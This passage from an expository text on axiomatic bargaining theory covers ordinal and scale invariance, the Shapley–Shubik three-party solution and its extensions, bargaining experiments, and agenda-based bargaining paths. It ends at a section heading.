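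None of this shows that a cautious person deserves less. The argument from objections explains why caution weakens someone who faces a real risk of breakdown, but an arbitrator who can impose a division may not care who would have given in. Bastianello and LiCalzi (2018), in *The probability to reach an agreement as a foundation for axiomatic bargaining*, avoid risk preferences and look for the agreement most likely to make the bargaining succeed. If two people decide independently whether to accept a proposal, the probability that both accept is the product of their individual probabilities. An analyst could estimate these acceptance probabilities without asking anyone about lotteries.

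### Comparisons between people, and Arrow's theorem

If only preferences matter, one person's gain cannot be compared with another's, but Kalai's egalitarian rule requires such comparisons. Rachmilevitch describes a setting in which they make sense. In it, a person's total utility is v(x) + t, where x is their share of the good and t is their wealth. Here v measures willingness to pay, so Ann's and Ben's gains are both in units of money.

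Even then, there may be a moral reason to ignore the unit. Suppose Ben's willingness to pay doubles for every possible share. Rachmilevitch observes that scale invariance, together with efficiency, leaves Ann's share the same, and calls this a principle of justice, since nobody gains an advantage from the other person's lower willingness to pay. Ignoring curvature is harder to defend in this way. The curve shows how quickly the value of an extra slice falls as a person gets more, which matters to anyone who cares where that slice does the most good.

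In work beginning in 1970, the economist Amartya Sen classified rules for collective decisions by the utility information they may use. Each type of information corresponds to a set of scale changes that must not affect the decision:

| Information available | Changes of scale that preserve it | A statement it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking | Separate increasing changes | Ann prefers x to y |
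| The relative size of each person's own gains | Separate affine changes | Ann gains twice as much from x to y as from y to z |
| Who is better off | One increasing change common to everyone | Ann is better off than Ben at x |
| Whose gain is larger | Separate zeros, common unit | Ann gains more than Ben from x to y |

An ordinally invariant bargaining solution can use only each person's ranking of the options. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 starts from the same restriction. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. Arrow proved that if such a rule respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, then one person is a dictator, whose strict preferences always prevail. Sen showed that this result still holds when the rule can also use the relative size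 of each person's own gains. In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti takes the two results to imply that reasonable collective choices require some comparison between people.

Nash's rule uses no such comparison and has no dictator, but it is not a counterexample because it also uses a disagreement point, d. If we know only Ann's utilities for x and y, changing the zero and unit of her scale can turn them into any other pair of numbers in the same order. If we also know her utility for d, the ratio of her gains, (u₁(x) − u₁(d))/(u₁(y) − u₁(d)), is the same on every affine scale. The product of gains can therefore rank x against y without a common unit. Arrow's independence condition forbids this use of d because it makes the ranking of x and y depend on a third option.

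The disagreement point helps much less if utilities are only ordinal. We can use it to identify which agreements each person would accept, but not to measure how much they gain. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* gives the example of two people who both prefer more cake to less. Their ordinal preferences are identical, so only a difference in what happens without an agreement could justify treating them differently. Shapley's theorem shows that a disagreement point is not enough to make an ordinally invariant compromise possible between two people, but it can be enough among three or more.

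### What the parties are dividing

An equal split of the good does not depend on how anyone measures utility. It gives both people something, and it is efficient if there is one divisible good and no lotteries. Shapley's theorem does not rule it out, because the split is defined by shares of the good, not by utilities.

Welfarism is the view that only the parties' utilities should matter. Chen and Maskin (1999) point out in *Bargaining, Production, and Monotonicity in Economic Environments* that welfarism excludes the equal split. In their example, Ann's utility rises at a rate of 2 until she has a quarter of the good, and at a rate of ⅔ after that. Ben's rises at a rate of ⅔ until he has three quarters, and then at a rate of 2. The feasible utilities form a triangle in which the two utilities sum to at most 1, so a symmetric and efficient welfarist solution must give each person a utility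 of ½, which requires giving Ann a quarter of the good and Ben the rest. An equal split would give Ann a utility of ⅔ and Ben ⅓.

John Roemer's critique of welfarism starts from similar concerns. In one of his examples, which de Clippel discusses, two people can agree on any lottery over three outcomes: the first gets a silver dollar, the second gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. Any solution that depends only on utilities and is efficient, symmetric and scale invariant must give the dollar and the car equal probabilities. Roemer expects real bargainers to give the dollar a much higher probability.

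If a solution can depend on the goods themselves, the axioms may instead restrict it too little. Roemer's *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* restates Nash's axioms for problems that specify the alternatives and the parties' utility functions, and shows that they hardly restrict the outcome. The solutions of different problems therefore have to be linked, which Roemer did with a condition on goods that only one person wants. If we hand those out first, the outcome for the remaining goods should be the same as if we had allocated everything together. Chen and Maskin note that in Roemer's setting this condition implies welfarism, even though it looks weaker. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon made a related objection in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare*, arguing that Roemer's axioms for equality of resources include principles that only a welfarist would accept.

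Chen and Maskin replaced Roemer's condition with one about production. Each person uses a private technology to turn a share of the goods into utility. Their three axioms are efficiency, equal utilities when both people have the same utility function, and technological monotonicity, which requires that neither person end up worse off if technology improves. Only the rule that efficiently equalizes utilities satisfies all three.

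Their proof starts with two people who have identical technologies and an efficient outcome that gives each a utility of v. It then changes the technologies in steps until they match the original problem, keeping (v, v) efficient throughout. No one can end up below v after an improvement or above v after a deterioration. Because (v, v) is efficient, both people must stay at v.

Splitting the inputs equally is monotone and treats identical people equally, but it can be inefficient. If output is the square of the input, each person gets only ¼ from half of the good, while a coin toss for all of it gives each an expected ½. Chen and Maskin note that the equal split satisfies all three axioms when there is one good and utilities are concave.

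A theory that takes the goods into account may still need comparable utilities, and Chen and Maskin's result conflicts with scale invariance. They suggest setting each utility scale so that the person's best outcome under any possible technology has utility 1. This avoids directly judging who is better off, but someone still has to decide which technologies are possible.

De Clippel gives another rule that uses both goods and preferences. For a single good, it finds the certain amount that each person likes as much as a proposed lottery, and chooses the lottery that makes the smaller of these amounts as large as possible. Suppose Ann, with utility √x, and Ben, with utility equal to his share, must use a lottery to decide who gets the whole good. Nash's rule gives each a probability of ½. De Clippel's rule gives Ann a probability of about 0.618, because a risky prospect is worth less to her.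 If they can divide the good, De Clippel's rule gives each of them half, while Nash's gives Ann a third. Both rules use the same measure of Ann's attitude to risk, but it lowers her share under Nash's rule when the good is divisible and raises her probability of getting the good under De Clippel's when it is not.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

To test whether people bargain as the invariance axioms predict, an experimenter has to know their utilities. Early experiments assumed that utility was linear in money. Roth and Malouf (1979), in *Game-theoretic models and the role of information in bargaining*, avoided this assumption by having people bargain over lottery tickets. A player with 40 percent of the tickets had a 40 percent chance of winning a personal prize and otherwise got nothing. Since there were only two possible payoffs, we can set the utility of the prize to 1 and of nothing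 to 0. The utility of 40 percent of the tickets is then 0.4, regardless of the size of the prize or the curvature of the player's utility for money.

If players care only about their own payoffs, the feasible utilities do not depend on the prizes or on whether the players know each other's. Nash's rule predicts an equal division of the tickets in every game. Players used isolated computer terminals, could send each other messages, and met a different opponent in each of four games. Eleven pairs knew both prizes, while in the other eight each player knew only their own. The last two columns show player 1's percentage of the tickets minus player 2's, averaged over the pairs:

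| Prizes for players 1 and 2 | Most tickets player 2 could get | Both prizes known | Only own prize known |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $1 | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1 and $1 | 60% | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 100% | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25 and $3.75 | 60% | 21.6 | 2.5 |

With unequal prizes, the players' expected winnings would be equal only if player 1 got 75 percent of the tickets and player 2 got 25 percent. Players who knew both prizes moved well over halfway towards this split when there was no limit on player 2's tickets. Those who knew only their own prize stayed close to an equal division.

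The second result seems to support scale invariance, but the players may simply have been equally dividing whatever they bargained over. *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Malouf, 1982) reports a further experiment that distinguishes these explanations. Players bargained over chips that they could exchange for money. In some games, player 1 could get at most 150 chips and player 2 at most 75, and each chip player 2 received meant two fewer for player 1. If utility is linear in money, scale invariance predicts that player 1 will get 37.5 more chips than player 2. When players did not know the value of each other's chips, the average differences were only between 2 and 7.3 chips. They were equalizing chips, which violates scale invariance even without information about the other player's money.

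One possible defence of the axioms is that players also care about each other's winnings, so tickets do not measure their utilities. But generosity alone does not fit the later evidence well. In the experiment in *The Role of Information in Bargaining* (Roth and Murnighan, 1982), one player could win $20 and the other $5. *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* (Roth and Schoumaker, 1982) reports that the agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. If generosity by the $20 player were the main cause, that player's knowledge should have mattered more. According to Alvin Roth's lecture slides *Nash Bargaining*, between 8 and 33 percent of these negotiations ended without an agreement, depending on what the players knew, even though disagreement was inefficient.

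Roth and Schoumaker proposed that information about prizes changes what people expect their opponents to accept. In their experiment, one player could win $40 and the other $10. Players first bargained against a computer they believed was a person. The program steered some players towards an equal division of the tickets, and others towards a division that gave 80 percent to the player with the $10 prize. When the players then bargained with each other, those with different expectations obtained different payoffs.

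These results count against the invariance axioms as predictions of how people bargain. Since ordinal invariance implies scale invariance, it fails wherever scale invariance does. An arbitrator can still defend either axiom as a standard of fairness, but not by appealing to how people bargain.

### Is the shape measured?

In any application, we can ask what observation would show that one utility curve is right and another wrong. For Ann, it could be her choice between a certain share and a gamble, or how much money she would pay for a larger share. If no such observation exists, the curve's shape reflects only how someone happened to write the utility down, and a solution that depends on that shape is partly arbitrary.

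Measuring an objective precisely does not settle which scale a bargain should use for it. Suppose a planner has to trade off the noise of a new road against its cost. The planner can record noise as sound intensity or in decibels, a logarithmic scale of intensity. Both scales rank the routes identically, and a meter can measure either accurately. But Nash's rule may choose different routes on the two scales. Meter readings can't show which scale reflects how much residents mind the noise, though residents' choices between quieter homes and lower rents might.

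Any such evidence must also be relevant to the decision. Choices among gambles are relevant when negotiations may break down, and willingness to pay when the parties can compensate each other in money. Without such evidence, the planner needs a rule that gives the same answer on both scales. That rule must draw on other information, such as the rankings of additional parties, the physical quantities at stake, or the geometry of the possible decisions.

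## Three or more parties: the Shapley–Shubik solution and its extensions

Shapley's proof for two parties uses a change of utility scales that leaves the bargaining problem the same but moves every compromise. With three parties no such change exists, so an ordinally invariant compromise is possible.

Suppose Carol joins Ann and Ben. The three divide one unit of the good, each person's utility equals their share, and they all get nothing if they fail to agree. The Pareto surface is now the triangle where u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1, with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1).

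### Why a third party makes a difference

Let f₁, f₂ and f₃ be continuous increasing functions that leave this problem unchanged, so they map 0 to 0 and the Pareto surface onto itself. The surface contains the points (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½). Their transformed versions must also lie on it, so

f₁(½) + f₂(½) = 1, f₁(½) + f₃(½) = 1 and f₂(½) + f₃(½) = 1.

These equations hold only if all three functions map ½ to ½. With only Ann and Ben, there is one equation, f₁(½) + f₂(½) = 1, which Shapley's transformation satisfies with ¼ and ¾.

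We can extend the argument to every other utility level. If Ann gets x and Ben gets y, Carol gets 1 − x − y, so

f₁(x) + f₂(y) = 1 − f₃(1 − x − y).

The right side depends only on the sum x + y, so we can write it as g(x + y). The result is a Pexider equation. Setting y = 0 gives f₁ = g, and setting x = 0 gives f₂ = g. So g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y), and the only continuous solutions are g(x) = cx. The corner (1, 0, 0) must stay on the surface, so f₁(1) = 1 and c = 1. The same reasoning applies to Carol's function. A change of scale that leaves the problem unchanged therefore leaves every agreement unchanged.

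Kıbrıs credits the economist Yves Sprumont with the general point that the two-party construction does not carry over to larger groups. In *A Note on Ordinally Equivalent Pareto Surfaces*, Sprumont (1997) studied which surfaces for three or more people can be turned into one another by increasing changes of scale.

Intuitively, Carol's utility links Ann's scale to Ben's. If Carol gets half of the good, the other half can go entirely to Ann or entirely to Ben. Carol's utility is the same either way, however we rescale the three utilities, so we can match Ann's utility from half of the good with Ben's without asking who enjoys it more.

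### The construction

The Shapley–Shubik solution uses such matches repeatedly. Its origin is slightly unclear. Kıbrıs traces it to a 1982 book by Shubik, which gives no source. William Thomson attributes it to Shapley. Roth mentioned a three-party ordinal rule, probably the same one, from a 1974 RAND report by Shapley and Shubik.

Starting from the disagreement point d, we look for a point x such that

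(d₁, x₂, x₃), (x₁, d₂, x₃) and (x₁, x₂, d₃)

all lie on the Pareto surface. In other words, any two parties could get their utilities in x if the third stayed at its disagreement utility. We then put x in the place of d and look for the next point in the same way. The solution is the limit of this sequence.

Safra and Samet explain why there is exactly one suitable x. Keep Carol at her disagreement utility and consider the efficient agreements between Ann and Ben, which form a curve. For each point (x₁, x₂) on the curve, we can calculate two numbers:

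- how much Carol could get if Ben kept x₂ and Ann fell back to d₁
- how much Carol could get if Ann kept x₁ and Ben fell back to d₂.

As we move along the curve in Ann's favour, the first number rises because x₂ falls, and the second number falls because x₁ rises. The two numbers are equal at exactly one point, and their common value there is x₃. In the equal-scales example, the curve is x₁ + x₂ = 1 and the numbers are 1 − x₂ and 1 − x₁, so they are equal when x₁ = x₂ = ½, which gives x₃ = ½.

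The point x = (½, ½, ½) is not feasible, because its utilities sum to 1.5. For three parties, the points in the sequence alternate between the two sides of the surface. Safra and Samet note that an infeasible point cannot really be a disagreement point, and suggest treating it as a technical step in the calculation.

Every step depends only on which points lie on the surface. Changing the utility scales therefore transforms x and every later point in the same way as the surface. Because the changes of scale are continuous, the limit is transformed in the same way too, so the solution is ordinally invariant.

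It also treats the parties symmetrically and ends on the Pareto surface. To see why the sequence converges in the example, let p be the common utility at one step. The next common utility q satisfies p + 2q = 1, so q = (1 − p)/2. Each step therefore halves the distance from ⅓ and reverses its direction. With n parties dividing one good, each step divides the distance from 1/n by n − 1. With two parties, n − 1 is 1, so the distance stays the same and the sequence does not converge, although suitable points x still exist.

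### Dividing a good among three people

Now suppose that Ann's utility is the square root of her share, while Ben's and Carol's still equal theirs. The Pareto surface becomes u₁² + u₂ + u₃ = 1. The first point x must satisfy x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₁² + x₃ = 1 and x₁² + x₂ = 1, which gives x₂ = x₃ = ½ and x₁ = √½. This is the same point as before in terms of shares. The following table compares the two calculations:

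| Step | Each person's share | Ann's utility if it equals her share | Ann's utility if it is the square root |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 0.375 | 0.612 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 0.3125 | 0.559 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.577 |

The three shares add up to more than one unit at odd-numbered steps and less than one unit at even-numbered steps. In both versions, each person ends up with a third of the good.

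Nash's rule also gives everyone a third on the original scales. When Ann's utility is the square root of her share, the rule maximizes √s₁ × s₂ × s₃, where the sᵢ are the shares, and gives the division (0.2, 0.4, 0.4). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ann even less, about 0.17, and the others about 0.41 each.

The Shapley–Shubik solution ignores the square root even if it reflects Ann's caution about gambles.

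The equal split does not depend on the particular utility functions, because whenever each person prefers more of a single divisible good, we can rescale each utility to equal that person's share. Kıbrıs suggests that this may help explain why equal division is so prominent in bargaining experiments, but his result applies only to three people, and he knew of no experiment with three.

If some people keep part of the good when negotiations fail, the solution divides the rest equally among everyone. For example, suppose Ann would have 0.4 without an agreement, the other two people would have nothing, and the remaining 0.6 would go to waste. The solution then adds 0.2 to each person's share, giving (0.6, 0.2, 0.2).

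In Chen and Maskin's two-person example, the feasible utilities form the usual triangle even though equal utilities require unequal shares. This cannot happen when three people divide a single good. By the Pexider argument, if their utilities start at zero and always add up to 1 when they use up the good, each person's utility must equal their share. A welfarist solution, which uses only the utilities, can therefore still select the equal split.

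The same reasoning limits what the solution can take into account. Suppose three villages share €90,000 for road repairs, and each wants as much money as possible. The solution gives each village €30,000, even if one has ten times as many residents as the others or has barely usable roads. Those facts affect how much a village benefits from the money, but not how it ranks the possible amounts.

### Which axioms single it out

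No ordinally invariant rule satisfies all of Nash's other axioms, so any characterization of the Shapley–Shubik solution must weaken at least one. In *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, Kıbrıs keeps efficiency and symmetry but weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives, the axiom that conflicts with nonaffine changes of scale.

Roth had already proposed a weaker independence axiom for problems with cardinal utilities. It applies only if the smaller set still contains the points where one party gets its ideal utility and the others get their disagreement utilities. This condition is compatible with affine changes of scale but can conflict with nonaffine ones.

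Kıbrıs therefore uses more reference points, which he calls the brace. These are the points on the Pareto surface that we find while constructing the solution. When three people divide one good, the brace starts with

(0, ½, ½), (½, 0, ½), (½, ½, 0), (½, ¼, ¼), (¼, ½, ¼), (¼, ¼, ½)

and continues towards the equal split. A party's ideal utility tells us what it could achieve as a dictator. Kıbrıs interprets the brace as extending this idea to coalitions. For example, (0, ½, ½) is an agreement that Ben and Carol might impose if Ann had no say.

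His axiom requires the solution to stay the same when the feasible set shrinks, provided that the disagreement point does not change and the original solution and the whole brace remain feasible. The Shapley–Shubik solution is the only three-party rule that satisfies this axiom together with ordinal invariance, efficiency and symmetry.

The proof resembles Nash's. We first choose utility scales that put the brace in the same position as in the equal-division problem, so that the Shapley–Shubik solution is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). We then form a larger feasible set by combining S with every version of S in which the parties swap places. This set is symmetric, and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) is efficient in it, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must choose that point. Because the larger set has the same brace as S, the weakened independence axiom implies that the rule also chooses (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in S. Ordinal invariance then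 gives the solution in the original scales.

An example from the same paper shows why the axiom cannot leave out even one point of the brace. Ann, Ben and Carol can reach any nonnegative utilities that add up to at most 24, and the solution gives each of them 8. Then some of the outcomes in which Ann gets less than either of the others become infeasible. If Ann gets nothing, Ben and Carol can now get only 10 each instead of 12. The agreement (8, 8, 8) and every point of the original brace except (0, 12, 12) are still feasible.

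The new sequence passes through (14, 10, 10), (9, 5, 5) and (11.5, 7.5, 7.5) and converges to about (10.7, 6.7, 6.7). Ann gains because Ben and Carol can do less well without her. Kıbrıs finds this intuitive because the lost options were all relatively bad for Ann. An axiom under which losing a single brace point changes nothing would require the solution to stay at (8, 8, 8). Kıbrıs shows that no rule can satisfy such an axiom together with ordinal invariance, efficiency and symmetry. Roth's weaker version of independence is also incompatible with those three properties.

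If we instead weaken the axiom by also requiring certain curves between the reference points to remain feasible, too many rules satisfy it. Kıbrıs gives an example of a rule that usually agrees with the Shapley–Shubik solution, but gives Carol only her disagreement utility when Ann and Ben can do unusually well that way. The rule still counts as symmetric, because the symmetry axiom applies only to problems in which the parties' positions are interchangeable.

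This characterization is a less persuasive argument for its solution than Nash's is for his. The weakened axiom applies only when an infinite set of points survives, and those points come from the procedure the axiom is supposed to justify. Someone who doubts that the brace matters to the bargainers has little reason to accept the axiom.

*Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining* (Kıbrıs 2004) gives another characterization that replaces independence with a form of monotonicity. It uses standard utility scales on which everyone's disagreement utility is 0, everyone's ideal utility is 1, and the brace and the curves connecting its points have fixed positions. For every three-party problem, exactly one change of scale produces this standard form over the range where nobody does worse than at disagreement.

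On these scales, the Shapley–Shubik solution gives everyone the same utility, as do the egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules. We can therefore think of the Shapley–Shubik solution as an egalitarian rule that gets its utility scales from the Pareto surface. Equal utility here means that the parties have reached corresponding positions relative to what the different coalitions could achieve, not that they are equally happy.

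An analyst could also draw some other rising path from the disagreement point in the standard scales and choose the agreement where it crosses the surface. Kıbrıs proves that the only rules satisfying ordinal invariance, efficiency and monotonicity are a class of these monotone path rules. The class contains infinitely many rules, of which only the Shapley–Shubik solution is symmetric. A stronger monotonicity condition leaves only the dictatorial rules.

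### Reaching the solution through offers

The axioms do not explain how three people might reach this agreement through negotiation. Vidal-Puga (2015), in *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule*, describes a game in which they could. The game has a fixed number of rounds, and players who have not agreed by the end get their disagreement utilities.

Suppose Ann makes the first offer, Ben responds, and Carol waits. If Ben rejects the offer, the round ends, and Carol decides whether to take his place as the next responder. If she does not, Ben makes the next offer to Ann. If Ben accepts Ann's offer, it becomes a provisional agreement, and Carol can try to replace it with a counteroffer to either of them.

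If Carol makes the counteroffer to Ann and Ann accepts it, Ben can let it stand or force another round. If Ann rejects it, Ben makes her a final offer, with the provisional agreement as the alternative. Carol can veto the final offer, which leaves everyone with the disagreement outcome. If Ann keeps the provisional agreement instead, Carol can demand another round.

We can work out how rational players would behave by reasoning backwards from the last round. When they divide one unit of a good, Vidal-Puga's result gives the following outcomes:

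| Number of rounds | Ann (first proposer) | Ben (first responder) | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 3/8 | 5/16 |

In the one-round game, Ann proposes to split the good equally with Ben, and Ben accepts. Carol then offers Ann the same half and takes Ben's half for herself. Ann accepts because she cannot do better by refusing. Ben could demand another round, but none are left, so everyone would get nothing.

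As the number of rounds increases, the outcome approaches an equal three-way split, and in other three-party problems it approaches the Shapley–Shubik solution. The players' positions matter a lot in short games, and the advantage switches back and forth as we add rounds.

The game never uses lotteries or randomly chosen proposers, so only the players' rankings affect their decisions. But the result needs two assumptions about what players do when they are indifferent. They must prefer to finish early, and a player in Carol's position who intends to demand another round must choose the option that hurts the first proposer most. Vidal-Puga defends the second assumption as a credible threat that is in Carol's interest. Without these assumptions, the outcome in the table is still an equilibrium, but other equilibria can exist.

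### Four or more parties

With four parties, there may be several points x from which to continue the construction, but with three there is at most one. Suppose two different points, x and y, both met the conditions for three parties. Then one point would be at least as good as the other for two of the parties, and better for at least one of those two. If we hold the third party at disagreement, both points give agreements on the Pareto surface, but one agreement is better for somebody and worse for nobody, which is impossible on a Pareto surface.

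With four people, two different points can both meet the conditions, because each can be better than the other for two people. Suppose all disagreement utilities are zero and the points are (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2). Replacing one person's utility with zero gives four agreements from each point. Of any two of these eight agreements, each is better than the other for somebody, so a single Pareto surface can pass through all eight. On that surface, both points meet the conditions.

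Safra and Samet report that Sprumont found a four-party example of this kind. They prove that at least one suitable point exists for any number of parties. But they doubt that any rule can select one of several points while treating the parties symmetrically and ignoring changes of scale. In the example above, choosing (2, 2, 1, 1) would favour the first two parties for no apparent reason.

They solve this by combining the points. If the current point lies below the Pareto surface, they take each party's lowest utility among the suitable points. If it lies above, they take the highest. For example, taking the lowest utilities from (2, 2, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2, 2) gives (1, 1, 1, 1). The combined point may not satisfy the original conditions, but it brings the sequence closer to the surface.

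Unlike averages, minimums and maximums work here because increasing changes of scale preserve them. For example, the average of 1 and 2 is 1.5. If we square the utilities, the average of 1 and 4 is 2.5, but the square of 1.5 is 2.25.

Safra and Samet prove that repeating this step always leads to an efficient agreement, and that the resulting solution is symmetric and ordinally invariant. With three parties, each step has only one suitable point, so the solution reduces to the Shapley–Shubik solution. When four people divide one good, each person's share starts at 0 and moves to 1/3, 2/9 and then 7/27, approaching 1/4.

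The method may be hard to apply because it requires knowing the lowest or highest utilities among all the suitable points. Samet and Safra later proposed a more direct extension. Suppose a fourth person, Dan, joins the others. We fix Dan's utility and find the most each of the other three could get if the remaining two stayed at their disagreement utilities. As we lower Dan's utility, these three amounts increase. At some level of Dan's utility, the other three could all receive their amounts at once if he went back to his disagreement utility.

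If the four are dividing one good and Dan has a share t, each of the others could get 1 − t if the other two got nothing. All three could have that much at once, with nothing for Dan, when 3(1 − t) = 1, which gives the agreement (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0). Putting each of the others in Dan's role gives three more agreements. Each person's utility at the next step is the lowest they receive in the agreements where someone else has Dan's role, or the highest if the current point is above the surface. Here the next step is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓), as in the earlier method.

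### A continuum of solutions

The direct extension is one member of a family with a parameter α between 0 and 1. When Dan's utility falls, the direct extension calculates what Ann could get if she alone benefited. The other versions give Ann only a fraction α of the benefit, measured by Dan's loss of utility, and divide the rest equally between Ben and Carol. They repeat this calculation for Ben and Carol and combine the results. Samet and Safra take the equation for these calculations from a theory of gradual bargaining, where it is also ordinally invariant.

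For every value of α, the solution is efficient, symmetric and ordinally invariant, and leaves no party worse off than at disagreement. Setting α = 1 gives the basic extension. The family also exists for three parties, where α = 1 gives the Shapley–Shubik solution.

Dividing a single good does not reveal any difference between these solutions. We can always rescale that problem to make it symmetric, so all of them must choose an equal split. But they can disagree when the parties' trade-offs are less regular. Consider again Kıbrıs's example, in which Ben and Carol can get only 10 each if Ann gets nothing. The equation for α below 1 requires a smooth surface, so we round off the edges very slightly. The solutions are then approximately:

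| Solution | Ann | Ben | Carol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley–Shubik (α = 1) | 10.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| α = ½ | 9.3 | 7.3 | 7.3 |

Ann gets about 44 percent of the total utility on these scales under one solution and 39 percent under the other. Both solutions depend only on the parties' rankings and the available options, so an arbitrator can't use invariance to choose between them. The arbitrator has to defend a particular value of α in some other way.

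Samet and Safra say that many other solutions outside their family have these properties, and note that α can also change from one step to the next. They also mention a solution, suggested by Shapley and presented by Calvo and Peters, that does not require repeated steps. In Vidal-Puga's one-round version of the bargaining game with more than three players, the outcome did not match any of Safra and Samet's solutions. With four players and one good, the first proposer gets a third, the last player gets two thirds, and the others get nothing.

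For three parties, Kıbrıs's axioms select a single solution. He limits his analysis to three parties because his method relies on convenient standard scales, which nobody had found for larger groups. Sprumont showed that standard forms of the surface exist for more than three parties, but they treat the parties very differently from one another. Kıbrıs reports Sprumont's warning that these forms "may be of little use to define attractive solutions".

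Once an arbitrator has chosen a solution by committing to a value of α, nobody can change the outcome by squaring a utility or taking its logarithm. The same α also applies to every problem the arbitrator will face. But an arbitrator who looks at the results before choosing α can still favour one party, within the range the solutions allow.

Later work has added little to this family of solutions. *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, Thomson's survey of about ten years of research, calls ordinal invariance "a very strong requirement" and cites Kıbrıs's characterization of the three-party solution. Other researchers have kept ordinal preferences but given the solution more information. Pérez-Castrillo and Wettstein, for example, use the physical goods behind the utilities to define a solution for any number of people. *Competitive equilibrium as a bargaining solution* (Alon and Lehrer,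 2019) specifies the resources, each party's preferences over bundles of goods, and the bundle each would have without an agreement. Its axioms lead to the allocations that a competitive market would produce. Shapley's theorem does not apply to such a solution, even for two parties, just as it does not apply to an equal split of the good.

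## Bargaining in small steps

To give two people an ordinally invariant compromise, a bargaining solution needs more information than the final feasible set and the disagreement point. The way the feasible set grew can provide that information.

In *Bargaining with an agenda*, O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2004) study negotiations that take up one issue after another, such as annual labour contracts, quarterly profit-sharing between partners, and peace talks that deal with territory before trade. At each stage, the parties agree on everything raised so far, and this agreement becomes the disagreement point for the next stage. The solution is therefore a path of agreements, one for each moment.

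### The equation for the path

The agenda is the growing family of feasible sets. The function T describes it, with T(u) being the time at which the utility vector u becomes feasible. The Pareto surface at time t consists of the points where T(u) = t. For example, suppose Ann and Ben divide a good that arrives steadily, so that an amount t has arrived by time t. If each person's utility equals the amount they receive, then T(u) = u₁ + u₂.

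Suppose n parties have reached an efficient agreement u, and the feasible set then grows for a short time Δt. Close to u, the new Pareto surface is almost flat, so the gains Δuᵢ that the parties can share satisfy

T₁Δu₁ + … + TₙΔuₙ = Δt,

where Tᵢ is the partial derivative of T with respect to party i's utility. If we now apply Nash's rule with u as the disagreement point, it maximizes the product of the gains. On a flat surface, this makes all the terms TᵢΔuᵢ equal, so each of them is Δt/n. Letting the steps shrink to zero gives the differential equation

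duᵢ/dt = 1/(nTᵢ).

If everyone else's utility stayed the same, party i's utility could rise at the rate 1/Tᵢ. The equation gives each party 1/n of this maximum rate, so with two parties, each gains half as fast as it could if the other gained nothing.

The equation can also be read as an equal division at the current rate of exchange. Along the Pareto surface, raising Ann's utility by one unit lowers Ben's by T₁/T₂ units, and the equation gives Ben exactly that many units for each unit Ann gains. The available options determine this rate, so the parties can compare their gains without an outside judgement about whose gain matters more.

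The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule leads to the same equation. On a flat surface, every efficient, symmetric and affine-invariant rule gives each party 1/n of its largest possible gain. O'Neill and colleagues prove that any such rule produces the same path in the limit, provided that treating the surface as flat makes no difference to the rule's outcome as the steps shrink.

### The same division on two scales

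When both utilities equal the amounts received, T₁ and T₂ are both 1. Each person's utility then rises at rate ½, so each has t/2 at time t and half of the good once all of it has arrived.

Now suppose that Ann's utility is the square root of her amount. The Pareto surface at time t becomes u₁² + u₂ = t, so T₁ = 2u₁ and T₂ = 1. The equation gives

du₁/dt = 1/(4u₁) and du₂/dt = ½.

If we multiply the first equation by 2u₁, the left side becomes the rate of change of u₁², and the right side becomes ½. So u₁² = t/2. Since u₁² is the amount Ann receives, she again gets half of the good. If we apply Nash's rule once to the whole good, she gets only a third on this scale.

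At the start, Ann has nothing, so T₁ is zero and the equation requires dividing by zero. O'Neill and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every partial derivative of T is positive. We can avoid dividing by zero by starting just after Ann and Ben have each received the same tiny amount. Each still has t/2 from then on.

### Five axioms

The equation also follows from axioms that do not mention Nash's rule. O'Neill and colleagues prove that it gives the only solution with these five properties:

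- Efficiency: the agreement is always on the current Pareto surface.
- Symmetry: if the agenda and the starting point look the same from every party's position, all parties have the same utility at every time.
- Affine invariance: Nash's condition on scales, applied to the whole path.
- Time consistency: if the parties start again from any agreement on the path, they continue along the same path.
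- Directional continuity: if the partial derivatives of T are nearly the same for two agendas around the starting point, the parties' utilities start to rise at nearly the same rates.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives is not on the list, and the feasible sets do not have to be convex.

The proof begins with the agenda T(u) = u₁ + … + uₙ, where efficiency and symmetry require equal gains. By directional continuity, the parties must start with equal gains in any agenda whose partial derivatives at the starting point all equal 1. Affine invariance then determines the path's initial direction in every other agenda, because we can choose each party's unit of utility to make its partial derivative equal 1, then convert the equal gains back to the original units. Time consistency lets us treat every later agreement as a new starting point, so the same argument determines the whole path.

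Without symmetry, the remaining axioms allow weighted versions of the equation, duᵢ/dt = wᵢ/Tᵢ, where the weights add up to 1. If Ann's weight is ¾, she gets three quarters of the steadily arriving good, whatever scale we use for her utility. The weights play the same role as the powers in the weighted Nash rules.

The axioms require only that the solution not change under affine transformations of the utilities, but the path is ordinally invariant for any number of parties, including two. O'Neill and colleagues call this surprising. They considered assuming ordinal invariance from the start to weaken another axiom, but found no appealing way to do so.

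### Why ignoring units is enough

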